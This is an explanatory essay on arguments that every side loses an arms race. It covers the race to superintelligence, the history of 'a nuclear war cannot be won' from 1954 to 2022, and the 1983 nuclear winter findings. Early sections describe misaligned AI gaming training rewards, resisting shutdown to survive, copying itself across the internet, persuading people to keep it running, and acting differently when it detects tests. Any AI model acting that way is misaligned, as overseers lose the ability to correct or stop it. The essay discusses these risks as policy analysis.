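# Arguments that everyone loses an arms race, from nuclear winter to superintelligent AI

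## What the shared-catastrophe argument says

The shared-catastrophe argument is the claim that a contest between rivals ends in a loss so large for every side that winning has no value. Statesmen and scientists first applied it to nuclear war. It became stronger in 1983, when a study known as TTAPS reported that smoke from burning cities could bring prolonged cold and darkness to the whole planet, including the attacker's own country. Since 2023 a similar claim about artificial intelligence has spread. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the competition to build human-level AI a "suicide race" because he expects whoever builds it first to lose control of it and ruin everyone. The opposing claim, called the adversary argument, is that restraint is dangerous because the rival will not restrain itself.

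Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains that matter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

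Misaligned AI pursues goals other than those its makers meant to give it. The problem comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central method, the trainer gives rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. The trainer also sees what a system does but not why, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training. People might notice and repair such a defect, but if they lose control, they can no longer correct or stop the system. Rendall and colleagues explain that misalignment could lead to loss of control because power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, which gives a capable system reason to resist a shutdown. The system could be dangerous without hating anyone, and Stephen Hawking compared the danger to that facing an anthill when someone builds a hydroelectric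 dam.

### The premises

The argument runs in four steps:

1. The contest, if it runs its course, will probably end in catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe will fall on every side, the winner included.
3. It is worse than losing to the rival.
4. Restraint can avert it.

If all four hold, each side has a selfish reason to want both sides to hold back. Nobody has to care about humanity.

For AI, the "probably" in the first premise is stronger than most experts' estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often near 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of about 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. The argument can still hold at these probabilities because the first and third premises trade off. The worse the catastrophe,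 the less likely it has to be to make the contest a bad bet.

The second premise follows from the reason advocates of an AI race give for wanting superintelligence. They expect it to bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state overpower all its rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a system able to defeat every other military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. They add that only a very sudden leap in ability could give such a lead, since rivals would otherwise catch up or interfere. A sudden leap would also leave the least time to work out methods of control.

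The restraint in the fourth premise can mean different things. In a nuclear crisis it means not firing. For Roussel and colleagues it means a moratorium on superintelligence. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, so restraint means only going slower and paying more attention to risk. Their results are therefore relevant to how fast countries should develop AGI, but much less to whether they should stop.

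### The adversary argument

The adversary argument is that the rival will not hold back and whoever comes second ends up at the winner's mercy, so one's own restraint changes only who wins.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lag of months could leave a country permanently behind, and that any arms-control agreement near superintelligence would be unstable because either side could so easily break out of it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes the passage at length. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, for the view that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". These are objections to the fourth premise, since someone can accept that the race is probably ruinous and still think that nobody can stop it.

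Other versions deny the third premise. The Cold War version was "Better dead than Red." Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could reason the same way about AI and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control or dominate. If the United States considers domination by a rival no better than extinction, it will build because that carries the smaller risk.

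That result depends on treating extinction and domination as equally bad. Suppose the Chinese project would also carry a 10 percent chance of losing control. Building and stopping are then equally bad if extinction is 2.25 times as bad as domination, and stopping is better if extinction is any worse than that. The physicist Arthur Compton gave extinction far more weight. When discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind.

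Aschenbrenner also answered the first premise, arguing that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then treat safety as an important goal. The second premise draws the least criticism, though Abraham and colleagues allow that one country might be able to shift more of the risk onto others.

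Rendall and colleagues write that China, the supposed rival, does not yet appear bent on racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, denies that the AI contest is clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

The shared-catastrophe argument conflicts with the adversary argument less than it appears to. It is a case for both states stopping, and the adversary argument is strongest against one state stopping alone.

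### One table, three situations

In a simple model, two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves or to race. If both restrain themselves, each scores 0. Winning the race is worth 4 and losing it is worth −4, so if both race with an even chance of winning, each state's expected payoff from the contest is 0. Racing also risks a catastrophe for both. If one state races, the expected harm to each side (probability times size) is 2. A second racer adds only 1, because it makes catastrophe more likely but the catastrophe can happen only once. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

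| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −6 | −3, −3 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −3 by racing and −6 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get −3, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each suspect does better by betraying the other.

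If the harm from one racer rises to 6, so that a second adds 3, A's best choice depends on what B does. If B holds back, A gets −2 by racing, so holding back is better. If B races, A gets −9 by racing and −10 by holding back, so A should race too. Each state now wants to hold back provided the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt. The last name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if they all stay to trap the stag, though any one of them may run off after a rabbit.

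If the harm rises again, to 10 and 5, racing brings A −6 when B restrains. When B races, A gets −15 by racing too and −14 by restraining. Restraint is then A's better choice whatever B does, so A would stop even if B carried on.

Katzke and Futerman place the race to superintelligence in the middle situation. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* does too, if the chance of catastrophe is high enough. Abraham and colleagues argue that the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the shared harm exceeds what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone, and Roussel and colleagues calculate numerical thresholds of this kind. The conditions are stricter for a state to do best by holding back whatever its rival does. In the RAND model, one reckless developer causes the full shared harm and a second adds none, so a state always does better to race if its rival is racing. Stopping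 alone makes sense only if each additional racer adds much to the harm.

So the middle situation does not refute the adversary argument, because a state that is sure its rival will race should still race. But the remedy changes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat on a one-off agreement even if it trusted the other, while in a trust dilemma it would cheat only if it feared the other would. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. Jervis is less reassuring in his classic international relations article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argues that, with no authority above states to enforce agreements, a state that cooperates alone can face disaster, and even states that all want to keep things as they are can end up worse off.

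Leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face, so a scientific finding can move two states from one situation to another without any change in their arsenals. The table has limits. According to *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a journal article, neither of these two games fits most of the conflicts that scholars have tried to explain with them. The table also reduces Washington and Beijing to two players making a single choice. It is useful for locating a disagreement, but much less useful for predicting what either government will do.

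### Where the common loss comes from

The harm in the table can have several origins, which call for different remedies. In the most familiar case, it comes from retaliation. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm in return. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might prevail in an all-out war with China but will not risk a major American city to do so. Since the harm comes from the rival's weapons, a state can hope to escape it by destroying those weapons in a first strike or by shooting down incoming missiles.

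Neither would protect an attacker from the side effects of its own attack. A large disarming strike could itself cause a nuclear winter, and the smoke would hurt the attacker even if the victim never fired back. Self-deterrence means being held back from attacking by the prospect of such harm. Compton's worry about the atmosphere was an extreme version, in which a single test would have been enough to cause the catastrophe.

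The third source is defeat by a party that neither side controls. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists four ways a race to superintelligence can end. In one, both sides keep racing, their systems become harder and harder to control, and "AI wins the race." Weapons against the rival are no use here either, but knowledge of how to align AI would remove the danger. Rendall and colleagues see this as a reason to share such knowledge, since no state gains when its rival loses control. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

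An AI race could also lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack data centres and chip factories first, hoping to keep the war limited. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, at least while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think such a war would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

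### Holding, using and building

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although nine now have them. Building the weapons and firing them are separate decisions, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats them as separate games. Suppose that building costs 1 and lets a state take 2 from an unarmed rival. A state that builds alone gains 1 while its rival loses 2, and if both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both build. In the firing game, each side gets 0 if both refrain, and a state that strikes first and suffers retaliation gets −2. If the other side is going to strike anyway, striking too brings −4 rather than −5, because it destroys some of the enemy's missiles. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side does better to refrain if it expects the other to refrain. Two states can therefore both arm and still go decades without firing their weapons.

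An uncontrollable AI allows no such second chance. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety concerns whom the essay quotes, writes that making it and "firing" it "are the same action." He concludes that deterrence cannot work, because a country that sat out the race has no way to retaliate once its rival's system is running. The essay draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. If building superintelligence is like launching the missiles, then deciding to build it can have the same structure as deciding to launch, and two states that trust each other not to build it have reason to hold back.

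Both readings assume that nobody can contain the system once it exists. Rendall and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on, so people can stop it only before it exists. A trained model does no harm if nobody runs it, but developers run their models throughout training and testing, so they can hardly build one without using it.

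Restraint on AI therefore has to begin during development, before any harm is visible and while people still disagree about which system would be dangerous. Experts are divided on whether anyone would detect misalignment in time. Rendall and colleagues note that today's most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

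## The phrase "a nuclear war cannot be won" from 1954 to 2022

On 12 March 1954 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, told a meeting of voters that a third world war would mean "the destruction of world civilization", as translated in TIME's *THE COLD WAR*. Until then Soviet leaders had taught that a new war would destroy capitalism and that the communist world would survive. Eleven days before the speech, the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Malenkov was stating the second premise of the shared-catastrophe argument, that every side loses, while his own government was building hydrogen bombs.

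Malenkov gave up the claim within weeks. In late April he promised the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that any aggressor who relied on atomic weapons "would be crushed", as TIME reported. Nikita Khrushchev, First Secretary of the Communist Party, told the other chamber that the result would be the collapse of capitalism. The Party's Central Committee still voted on 31 January 1955 to remove Malenkov as premier, and the sentence about civilization was one of the charges.

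### Why Khrushchev and Molotov objected

Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's first objection was doctrinal. According to the Wilson Center's translated record, *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), he told the meeting that communists existed to overthrow capitalism and that Marx had foreseen their triumph a century before. That theory did not allow for a war that destroyed both systems. Molotov added that no science could justify Malenkov's statement. He dismissed a similar warning from the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie as "gibberish" and complained that Palmiro Togliatti, the Italian communist leader, had just repeated it.

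The second objection, which does not depend on Marxism, concerned morale. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) records Khrushchev reading the Central Committee's decree to communist members of the Supreme Soviet on 8 February. The Committee reasoned that people who expect a war to destroy everyone will do less to oppose those preparing it, which would suit an enemy who hoped to get his way by "atomic blackmail". Khrushchev said that Malenkov's catchphrase could only "demobilize people", and that the Party had always taught that war would end capitalism and expand Soviet borders.

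The point about blackmail is the strongest part of the case, though the objection doesn't show that Malenkov was wrong. In a crisis where both sides would lose everything by fighting, the side that looks more frightened is likely to give way. A leader can therefore believe that nuclear war would ruin his own country and still want nobody on his side to say so.

How far the accusers believed what they said is uncertain, because the meeting also ended a power struggle. The decree accused Malenkov of a long association with Lavrenti Beria, the executed security chief, of being willing to give up East Germany, and of favouring consumer goods over heavy industry. Malenkov had apparently protested that his colleagues saw the March speech before he gave it. In February he accepted every charge, and they made him minister of electric power stations. His resignation letter mentioned his inexperience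 and the poor state of farming but not his warning about the end of civilization.

### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Mao's reply

Five months later, people whom the Central Committee had no power to dismiss made the same claim. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement, which Albert Einstein signed in the last days of his life, and read it to the press in London on 9 July 1955. The eleven signatories included Joliot-Curie, whom Molotov had mocked in January.

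The Russell–Einstein Manifesto gave a reason Malenkov had not spelled out for why everyone would lose a nuclear war. Hydrogen bombs exploded near the ground would throw radioactive particles into the upper air that would fall far from the target. Nobody knew how far the particles would spread, but the manifesto said that a war with many such bombs might end the human race. If so, an attacker would have reason to fear its own weapons as well as the enemy's retaliation.

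The signatories also saw that the fear might not lead to restraint. They expected any peacetime promise to give up hydrogen bombs to lapse once war began, because a side that built them while its enemy did not would win. They concluded that governments had to renounce war itself, but still thought an agreement to abandon nuclear weapons was worthwhile because it would reduce tension between East and West and the fear of a sudden attack.

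Mao Zedong took the opposite view in a speech to communist party leaders from around the world in Moscow in November 1957. He recalled arguing with a foreign statesman who thought an atomic war would wipe out mankind. Mao had answered that even if half of mankind died, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would become socialist. In time, he said, the population would recover.

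This denies the third premise, that the catastrophe is worse than losing to the rival. It also fits the bargaining logic of the 1955 decree. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and a country that could not retaliate had good reason to appear unafraid. Mao may have meant it literally, or he may have been telling Washington that threats would not work. We cannot tell which from the speech alone. By 1963 Khrushchev's party had moved back towards Malenkov's position. In an open letter during its quarrel with the Chinese, the Soviet leadership argued that a nuclear bomb does not distinguish between imperialists and working people.

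### Plans to fight and win, 1977–1982

American officials argued for much of the 1970s about whether Soviet leaders believed that a nuclear war could not be won. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, said they did not. In 1976 he led Team B, a panel of outside experts that the CIA invited to write a rival estimate of Soviet intentions. The next year he published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*.

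Pipes argued that Americans thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide and wrongly assumed that Moscow did too. Soviet military writers, he wrote, treated it as a war like any other, to be won by striking first, destroying the enemy's weapons, keeping larger forces and protecting one's own population. He added that a country that had lost tens of millions of people to war, famine and purges since 1914 would not share the American idea of unacceptable damage.

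Khrushchev's words to his colleagues in 1955 support Pipes, but they were more than twenty years old. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964, said the opposite. In October 1981, after Ronald Reagan had speculated that the two powers might exchange battlefield nuclear weapons without a wider war, Brezhnev told *Pravda* that only someone bent on suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. The interview is weak evidence about Soviet war plans, because Western Europeans were bound to read it. Military textbooks may instead overstate a government's willingness to go to war, since generals have to plan for wars that it may never intend to fight.

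In their 1980 article "Victory Is Possible", Colin Gray and Keith Payne of the Hudson Institute complained that many US officials considered nuclear war impossible to survive, and that this belief had a "pervasive and malign effect" on defence planning. Like Khrushchev, they held that believing both sides would lose a nuclear war weakened the side that believed it. A copy of the article survives at the Reagan Library in a White House aide's file on the antinuclear movement, titled *Nuclear Freeze (15 of 16)*.

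Their argument started from the United States' promise to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. A president who expected Soviet retaliation to destroy America would hesitate to keep that promise, and Soviet leaders could see this. Gray and Payne called the hesitation "self-deterrence", although the harm they had in mind was Soviet retaliation, not the side effects of an American attack.

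In the 1970s the Pentagon had tried to solve the problem with limited nuclear options, which were strikes of a handful to several dozen warheads. Gray and Payne saw no reason why the Soviet Union, after responding in kind, should be the one to stop if American cities were as exposed as Soviet ones. They argued that small strikes would help only a country that could win the larger war that followed.

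Gray and Payne therefore wanted forces and defences that would let the United States defeat the Soviet state and then recover. The targets would include Soviet leaders, their communications and the KGB, and they hoped that such a centralised country would then fall apart. They conceded that a Soviet response could kill tens of millions of Americans, but they thought existing policy was worse because it risked those deaths without any idea of what success would be. They also insisted that the purpose was deterrence, arguing that a threat would be more credible if the country making it had a plan for surviving the war.

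A critic who thinks nuclear war unwinnable can argue that it would be hard to end, because a strike that killed the Soviet leadership would also kill the people able to order Soviet forces to stop. Gray and Payne themselves thought communications might break down so fast that both sides would simply carry out their war plans. If so, the claim that America could keep its losses low enough to recover depended on defences that did not exist.

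These ideas had supporters in government when Reagan became president in January 1981. By November of that year, 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that had opposed arms control under President Carter, had joined the administration, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in Boston Review. Reagan was also a member. He later recalled that some people in the Pentagon had thought about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Pipes joined the National Security Council staff.

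### Reagan's use of the phrase, 1982–1984

On 31 March 1982, a reporter asked Reagan whether a nuclear war would be winnable. He answered that he did not believe there could be any winners, and that "everybody would be a loser". On 17 April, in a radio address from Camp David, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

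Scientists announced the nuclear winter findings in the autumn of 1983, a year and a half after Reagan first used the phrase, so the findings cannot be its source. Reagan was talking about the destruction that Soviet and American warheads would cause directly. Later accounts often obscure this order of events by misdating the phrase. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) that Reagan first used it in Tokyo in November 1983, and the European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought* dates it to the Geneva summit of 1985.

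Reagan spent most of the April address arguing for more weapons (Reagan Library, 1982). He credited 37 years without a world war to the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. He said the United States had upset that balance by holding back in the 1970s while the Soviet Union built up its forces. He rejected the popular demand for a nuclear freeze, in which both sides would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, saying it would lock in a Soviet lead. He also warned that the Soviet Union would not come to the conference table "bearing gifts".

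In a single speech, he used the shared-catastrophe argument against firing nuclear weapons and the adversary argument for building them. He committed to seeking reductions, in talks on intermediate-range missiles that had already begun and in new talks on long-range ones, but not to any particular cut. The administration kept asking Congress for the MX, a new long-range missile, and preparing to station cruise and Pershing missiles in Western Europe.

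Other parts of the government still spoke of winning. Six weeks after the address, *The New York Times* reported on a Pentagon planning document that called for forces able to "prevail" in a long nuclear war.

By January 1984, tensions had increased. The first of the new American missiles had reached Europe, and Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. On 16 January, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech on relations with the Soviet Union. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, drafted it with what Moscow could accept in mind, and Reagan wrote the ending.

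Nine days later Reagan repeated the phrase in his State of the Union address, speaking directly to the Soviet people. He called it the only sane policy if both countries were to "preserve our civilization", which was close to what Malenkov had said thirty years before. He added that the only value in having nuclear weapons was to make sure that nobody ever used them, and asked whether it would be better to do away with them entirely. The phrase bound neither government to anything, and the missile deployments in Europe continued, as did the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme Reagan had announced in 1983 to shoot down incoming missiles.

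The Strategic Defense Initiative made sense for a leader who, like Reagan, thought nuclear war was unwinnable because of the enemy's missiles. Soviet leaders could see it quite differently, because a country safe from retaliation might be able to win a nuclear war.

### The Geneva statement of 1985

Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first met in Geneva in November 1985. Nobody had drafted a final statement, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet Foreign Ministry negotiated the wording through the last night. George Shultz, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that they finished at about six in the morning, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. The department's historians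 found no formal record of the negotiation.

It is therefore unclear who first proposed the sentence at Geneva. The National Security Archive describes it as something Gorbachev obtained after failing to get Reagan to drop SDI. In an interview with The Foreign Service Journal (2016), Shultz pointed out that Reagan had already used it in his State of the Union message. Reagan had been repeating the words for three years, so Gorbachev is unlikely to have needed to press hard for them.

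In the text from the Reagan Library (1985), the two leaders agreed that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. They also spoke of preventing any war between them, nuclear or conventional, and promised not to seek military superiority. Gray and Payne had thought superiority necessary for any limited use of nuclear weapons to make sense, so the promise rejected a condition their strategy depended on. But the statement included no test for showing that either side had broken it.

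The arms provisions were also loose. The leaders agreed to speed up the negotiations, endorsed the principle of halving nuclear arms "appropriately applied", and backed the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. None of this stopped a weapons programme. Work on SDI continued, the first MX missiles entered service the following year, and the Soviet Union kept deploying a new mobile long-range missile. The National Security Archive recounts that Gorbachev stressed the sentence about nuclear war and played down the quarrel over SDI, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had kept SDI.

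Two years later, in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershings and the Soviet SS-20s. The Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* used the phrase "a nuclear war cannot be won" in the headline to its excerpts from the statement they issued at that meeting.

### Reply to protest, or sincere belief?

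Wittner argues in Boston Review that public protest pushed Reagan into both the language and the treaties. The timing supports this argument, since Reagan adopted the phrase while the campaign for a freeze was gaining support across the United States and mass demonstrations were filling Western European cities. That spring Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials from across the government in responding to the campaign. He told each of them to make at least four public appearances within thirty days, at colleges, on drive-time radio and before civic groups. After the president's trip to Europe in June, the head of the government's information agency reported that Reagan's sympathy with the peace movement's fears had been the most compelling part of his new image.

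Reagan's behaviour towards the protesters also fits. He told them he was with them and then fought their main proposal, a nuclear freeze, in Congress. In November 1982 he claimed that Soviet agents had instigated the freeze movement. During the 1984 campaign his strategist Richard Wirthlin still regarded public fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability" for the president.

Evidence that Reagan was sincere predates the protests. The Heritage Foundation's 2006 lecture *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces his hatred of nuclear weapons to the 1940s, when his film studio apparently kept him from publicly taking part in an antinuclear event. A 2022 article in The Foreign Service Journal attributes the 1984 sentence to his "loathing" of the idea of using nuclear weapons. Krepon thinks few people knew of these views at the time, so the sentence convinced almost nobody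 until Reagan began to act on it.

Much of this comes from admirers of Reagan who spoke after the treaties had made him look wise. His actions when the belief was politically risky are better evidence. In 1984 he took the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, aside and told him that his dream was a world without nuclear weapons. He still faced an election then, but he had none left to fight in January 1986, when he welcomed Gorbachev's proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons, to the dismay of his own security officials. When he signed the 1987 treaty, the Conservative Caucus took out newspaper advertisements accusing him of appeasement. He would have had little reason to go this far if he had only been trying to quiet demonstrators.

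Wittner argues that the political pressure never went away. Congress would not pay for new missiles without serious negotiations, and it funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted. Allied governments feared their own voters. Shultz told his staff in 1986 that the president truly wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, but even he added that the subject was "a political hot button".

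Protest explains why Reagan said the words in April 1982, after more than a year in office, and why his staff spread them so eagerly. It is a much weaker explanation for why he kept pushing his own officials towards abolition, and Wittner grants that Reagan was more open to disarmament than many people realised. But even if Reagan was completely sincere, that would not have required him to stop building weapons, because he thought a strong arsenal prevented nuclear war.

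### The five-power statement of 2022

The phrase fell out of favour in Washington in the late 2010s. Krepon wrote in 2019 that the Trump administration had great difficulty repeating it, for fear that the words might weaken deterrence. The same objection had been raised in 1955, but this time it came from the country that had made the phrase famous. *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Reject Nuclear War* (Bugos and Masterson, 2022) reports that in 2020 China proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopt the phrase together, and that the United States balked.

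President Biden was more willing to repeat the phrase, and he and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Putin and Xi Jinping did the same twelve days later. The PIR Center's *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022) describes how Russia then urged all five powers to join in. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that included the phrase.

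Russia and China each claimed some credit for the joint statement. TASS's *Joint statement of five nuclear powers' leaders initiated by Russia* reports the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman as saying that Russia had started the project and formulated the document. Pekingnology's *Joint statement from five nuclear-weapon states on preventing nuclear war* gives China's account, in which Beijing had promoted the passage reaffirming that the five do not target nuclear weapons at one another or at any other state. The statement was partly addressed to countries without nuclear weapons, whose representatives the five had expected to face that week at a conference reviewing the treaty. The arms-control expert Marc Finaud, cited by the PIR Center, said the five had acted after demands from those countries and from campaign groups.

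The statement added little to the five states' existing obligations. They repeated their duty under the treaty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, and they said they would maintain safeguards against unauthorised or accidental use. They also declared that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war, which left the argument for keeping them unchallenged. All five were renewing or enlarging their arsenals. Britain had raised the ceiling on its warheads the year before, China was digging hundreds of new missile silos, and the United States and Russia were each developing a new long-range missile. Beatrice Fihn, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, complained that the five were doing "exactly the opposite" of what they had written.

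Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to the PIR Center, thought it banal for the five states to call nuclear war bad, but he valued the statement because it would be worrying if they could not say even that.

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert. Later that year the Russian Foreign Ministry "fully" reaffirmed the January statement, The Jerusalem Post reported. Moscow could claim to be consistent because the leaders had promised to avoid war among the five nuclear powers, and Ukraine was not one of them.

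## The nuclear winter findings of 1983

When Ronald Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, he was thinking of the warheads' direct effects. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist working in West Germany, and John Birks of the University of Colorado were studying the smoke such a war would produce. In "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon", a 1982 article in the Swedish journal *Ambio*, they argued that thousands of explosions would set fire to cities, forests, farmland and oil and gas fields. They estimated, as quoted on the website AZ Quotes, that the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly to less than a hundredth of its normal strength.

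Earlier studies had looked mainly at dust. According to *Wintry Doom* (2022), a history from the American Institute of Physics, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1975 that a nuclear war would probably not push the climate outside its normal range. Crutzen read the panel's report after a trip to Brazil, where he had collected smoke from burning forests, and he worried that the panel had not taken full account of smoke. Scouras, Ice and Proper point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) that the article he wrote with Birks did not deal with temperature at all.

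### From burning cities to failed harvests

The astronomer Carl Sagan, known to millions of Americans from his television series *Cosmos*, explained the process to the public in "Nuclear Winter", an article in the magazine *Parade*. An explosion in the air over a city starts fires, while an explosion at ground level, which an attacker would use against a missile silo, throws up fine soil. Sagan (1983) estimated more than 100,000 tons of soil for every megaton of explosive force, which is equivalent to a million tons of TNT.

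How much of a city then burns depends on the weather, the terrain and the buildings. Scouras and colleagues note that broken gas lines help a fire spread, while rubble can smother it. On flat ground with little wind, many small fires may merge into a firestorm. In a firestorm, air rushes in from every side towards a rising central column, and almost everything flammable burns.

City fires give off black, oily smoke containing soot that absorbs sunlight very well. Each further layer of soot absorbs a fixed share of the remaining light. If one layer lets through a tenth of the light, two let through a hundredth and three let through a thousandth. A moderate amount of soot can therefore cause most of the damage, and much larger amounts add comparatively little.

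How long the smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere, but almost no rain falls in the stratosphere above it, where particles take about a year to come down. A burning city is hot enough to push smoke a long way up. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a later scientific assessment, estimates that such a fire could give off 10 to 100 times as much heat as the ground normally absorbs from the sun. Sunlight then warms the soot and the air around it, which can lift the smoke further.

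The smoke encircles the globe within one or two weeks. The upper air warms because the soot there absorbs sunlight, while the ground cools because little sunlight reaches it. Warm air above cold air also stops the usual mixing, which could keep the smoke up longer. Sagan and his colleagues had seen something similar on Mars in 1971, when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived during a planet-wide dust storm and measured a warm atmosphere above an unusually cold surface. Earth's oceans hold so much heat that they would cool by only a few degrees, so coasts would suffer less than the interiors of continents.

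Cooling far too mild to freeze the sea can still destroy crops. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by about 1°C, and hard frosts ruined the following summer in Europe and America. Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, that a fall of 12 to 15 degrees would end wheat and corn production in the United States even if every farm and road were intact. American cities had about a week's supply of food. Countries that took no part in the war would go hungry too, because many of them relied on imported grain and North America was the main dependable exporter.

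The United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric tests before 1963 without causing a nuclear winter. Sagan answered that the tests were spread over many years and took place over desert, coral and tundra, where there was little to burn.

### How the TTAPS group calculated the cooling

The five scientists whose initials make up TTAPS had worked on other kinds of dirty atmosphere. Richard Turco, who gave nuclear winter its name, had spent years on the effects of nuclear weapons and had helped to model the dust from the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. Brian Toon, James Pollack and Sagan had moved from Martian dust to volcanoes, and found that the cooling they calculated agreed well with measurements after real eruptions. Thomas Ackerman, like Toon and Pollack, worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Smithsonian magazine's *When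 Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* cites the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, who knew all five, as saying that Sagan was less central to the science than the public came to think and was not a major scientific contributor to the paper.

For each imagined war, the group estimated how much smoke and dust would rise, how high it would go, how long it would last and how strongly it would absorb light, as Physics Today explained in 1985. They then fed these figures into a one-dimensional model, which follows a single column of air and treats it as the average of a hemisphere. At each height, the model calculates how much sunlight the particles absorb, how much heat escapes towards space and how much heat rising air carries upwards. It allows particles to sink or wash out with the rain, but leaves out the winds that would blow them sideways and the sea breezes that would warm the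 land.

*Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), published in *Science* that December, reported that many possible wars of several thousand megatons would reduce average daylight to a few percent of normal and that land temperatures could fall to −15 to −25°C. These are temperatures the land would reach, although Smithsonian magazine presents them as a drop in the average global temperature. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), the same five scientists put their 1983 estimates of the temperature drop at 10 to 25 degrees averaged over land and 30 to 35 degrees in the middle of continents.

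Sagan wrote in *Parade* that the land would stay below freezing for months, even if the war came in summer. The model used the year's average sunlight and had no seasons, so his claim about a summer war was an inference from its results. Recovery would take between several months and a few years, long enough to ruin two or more harvests but far too short for an ice age.

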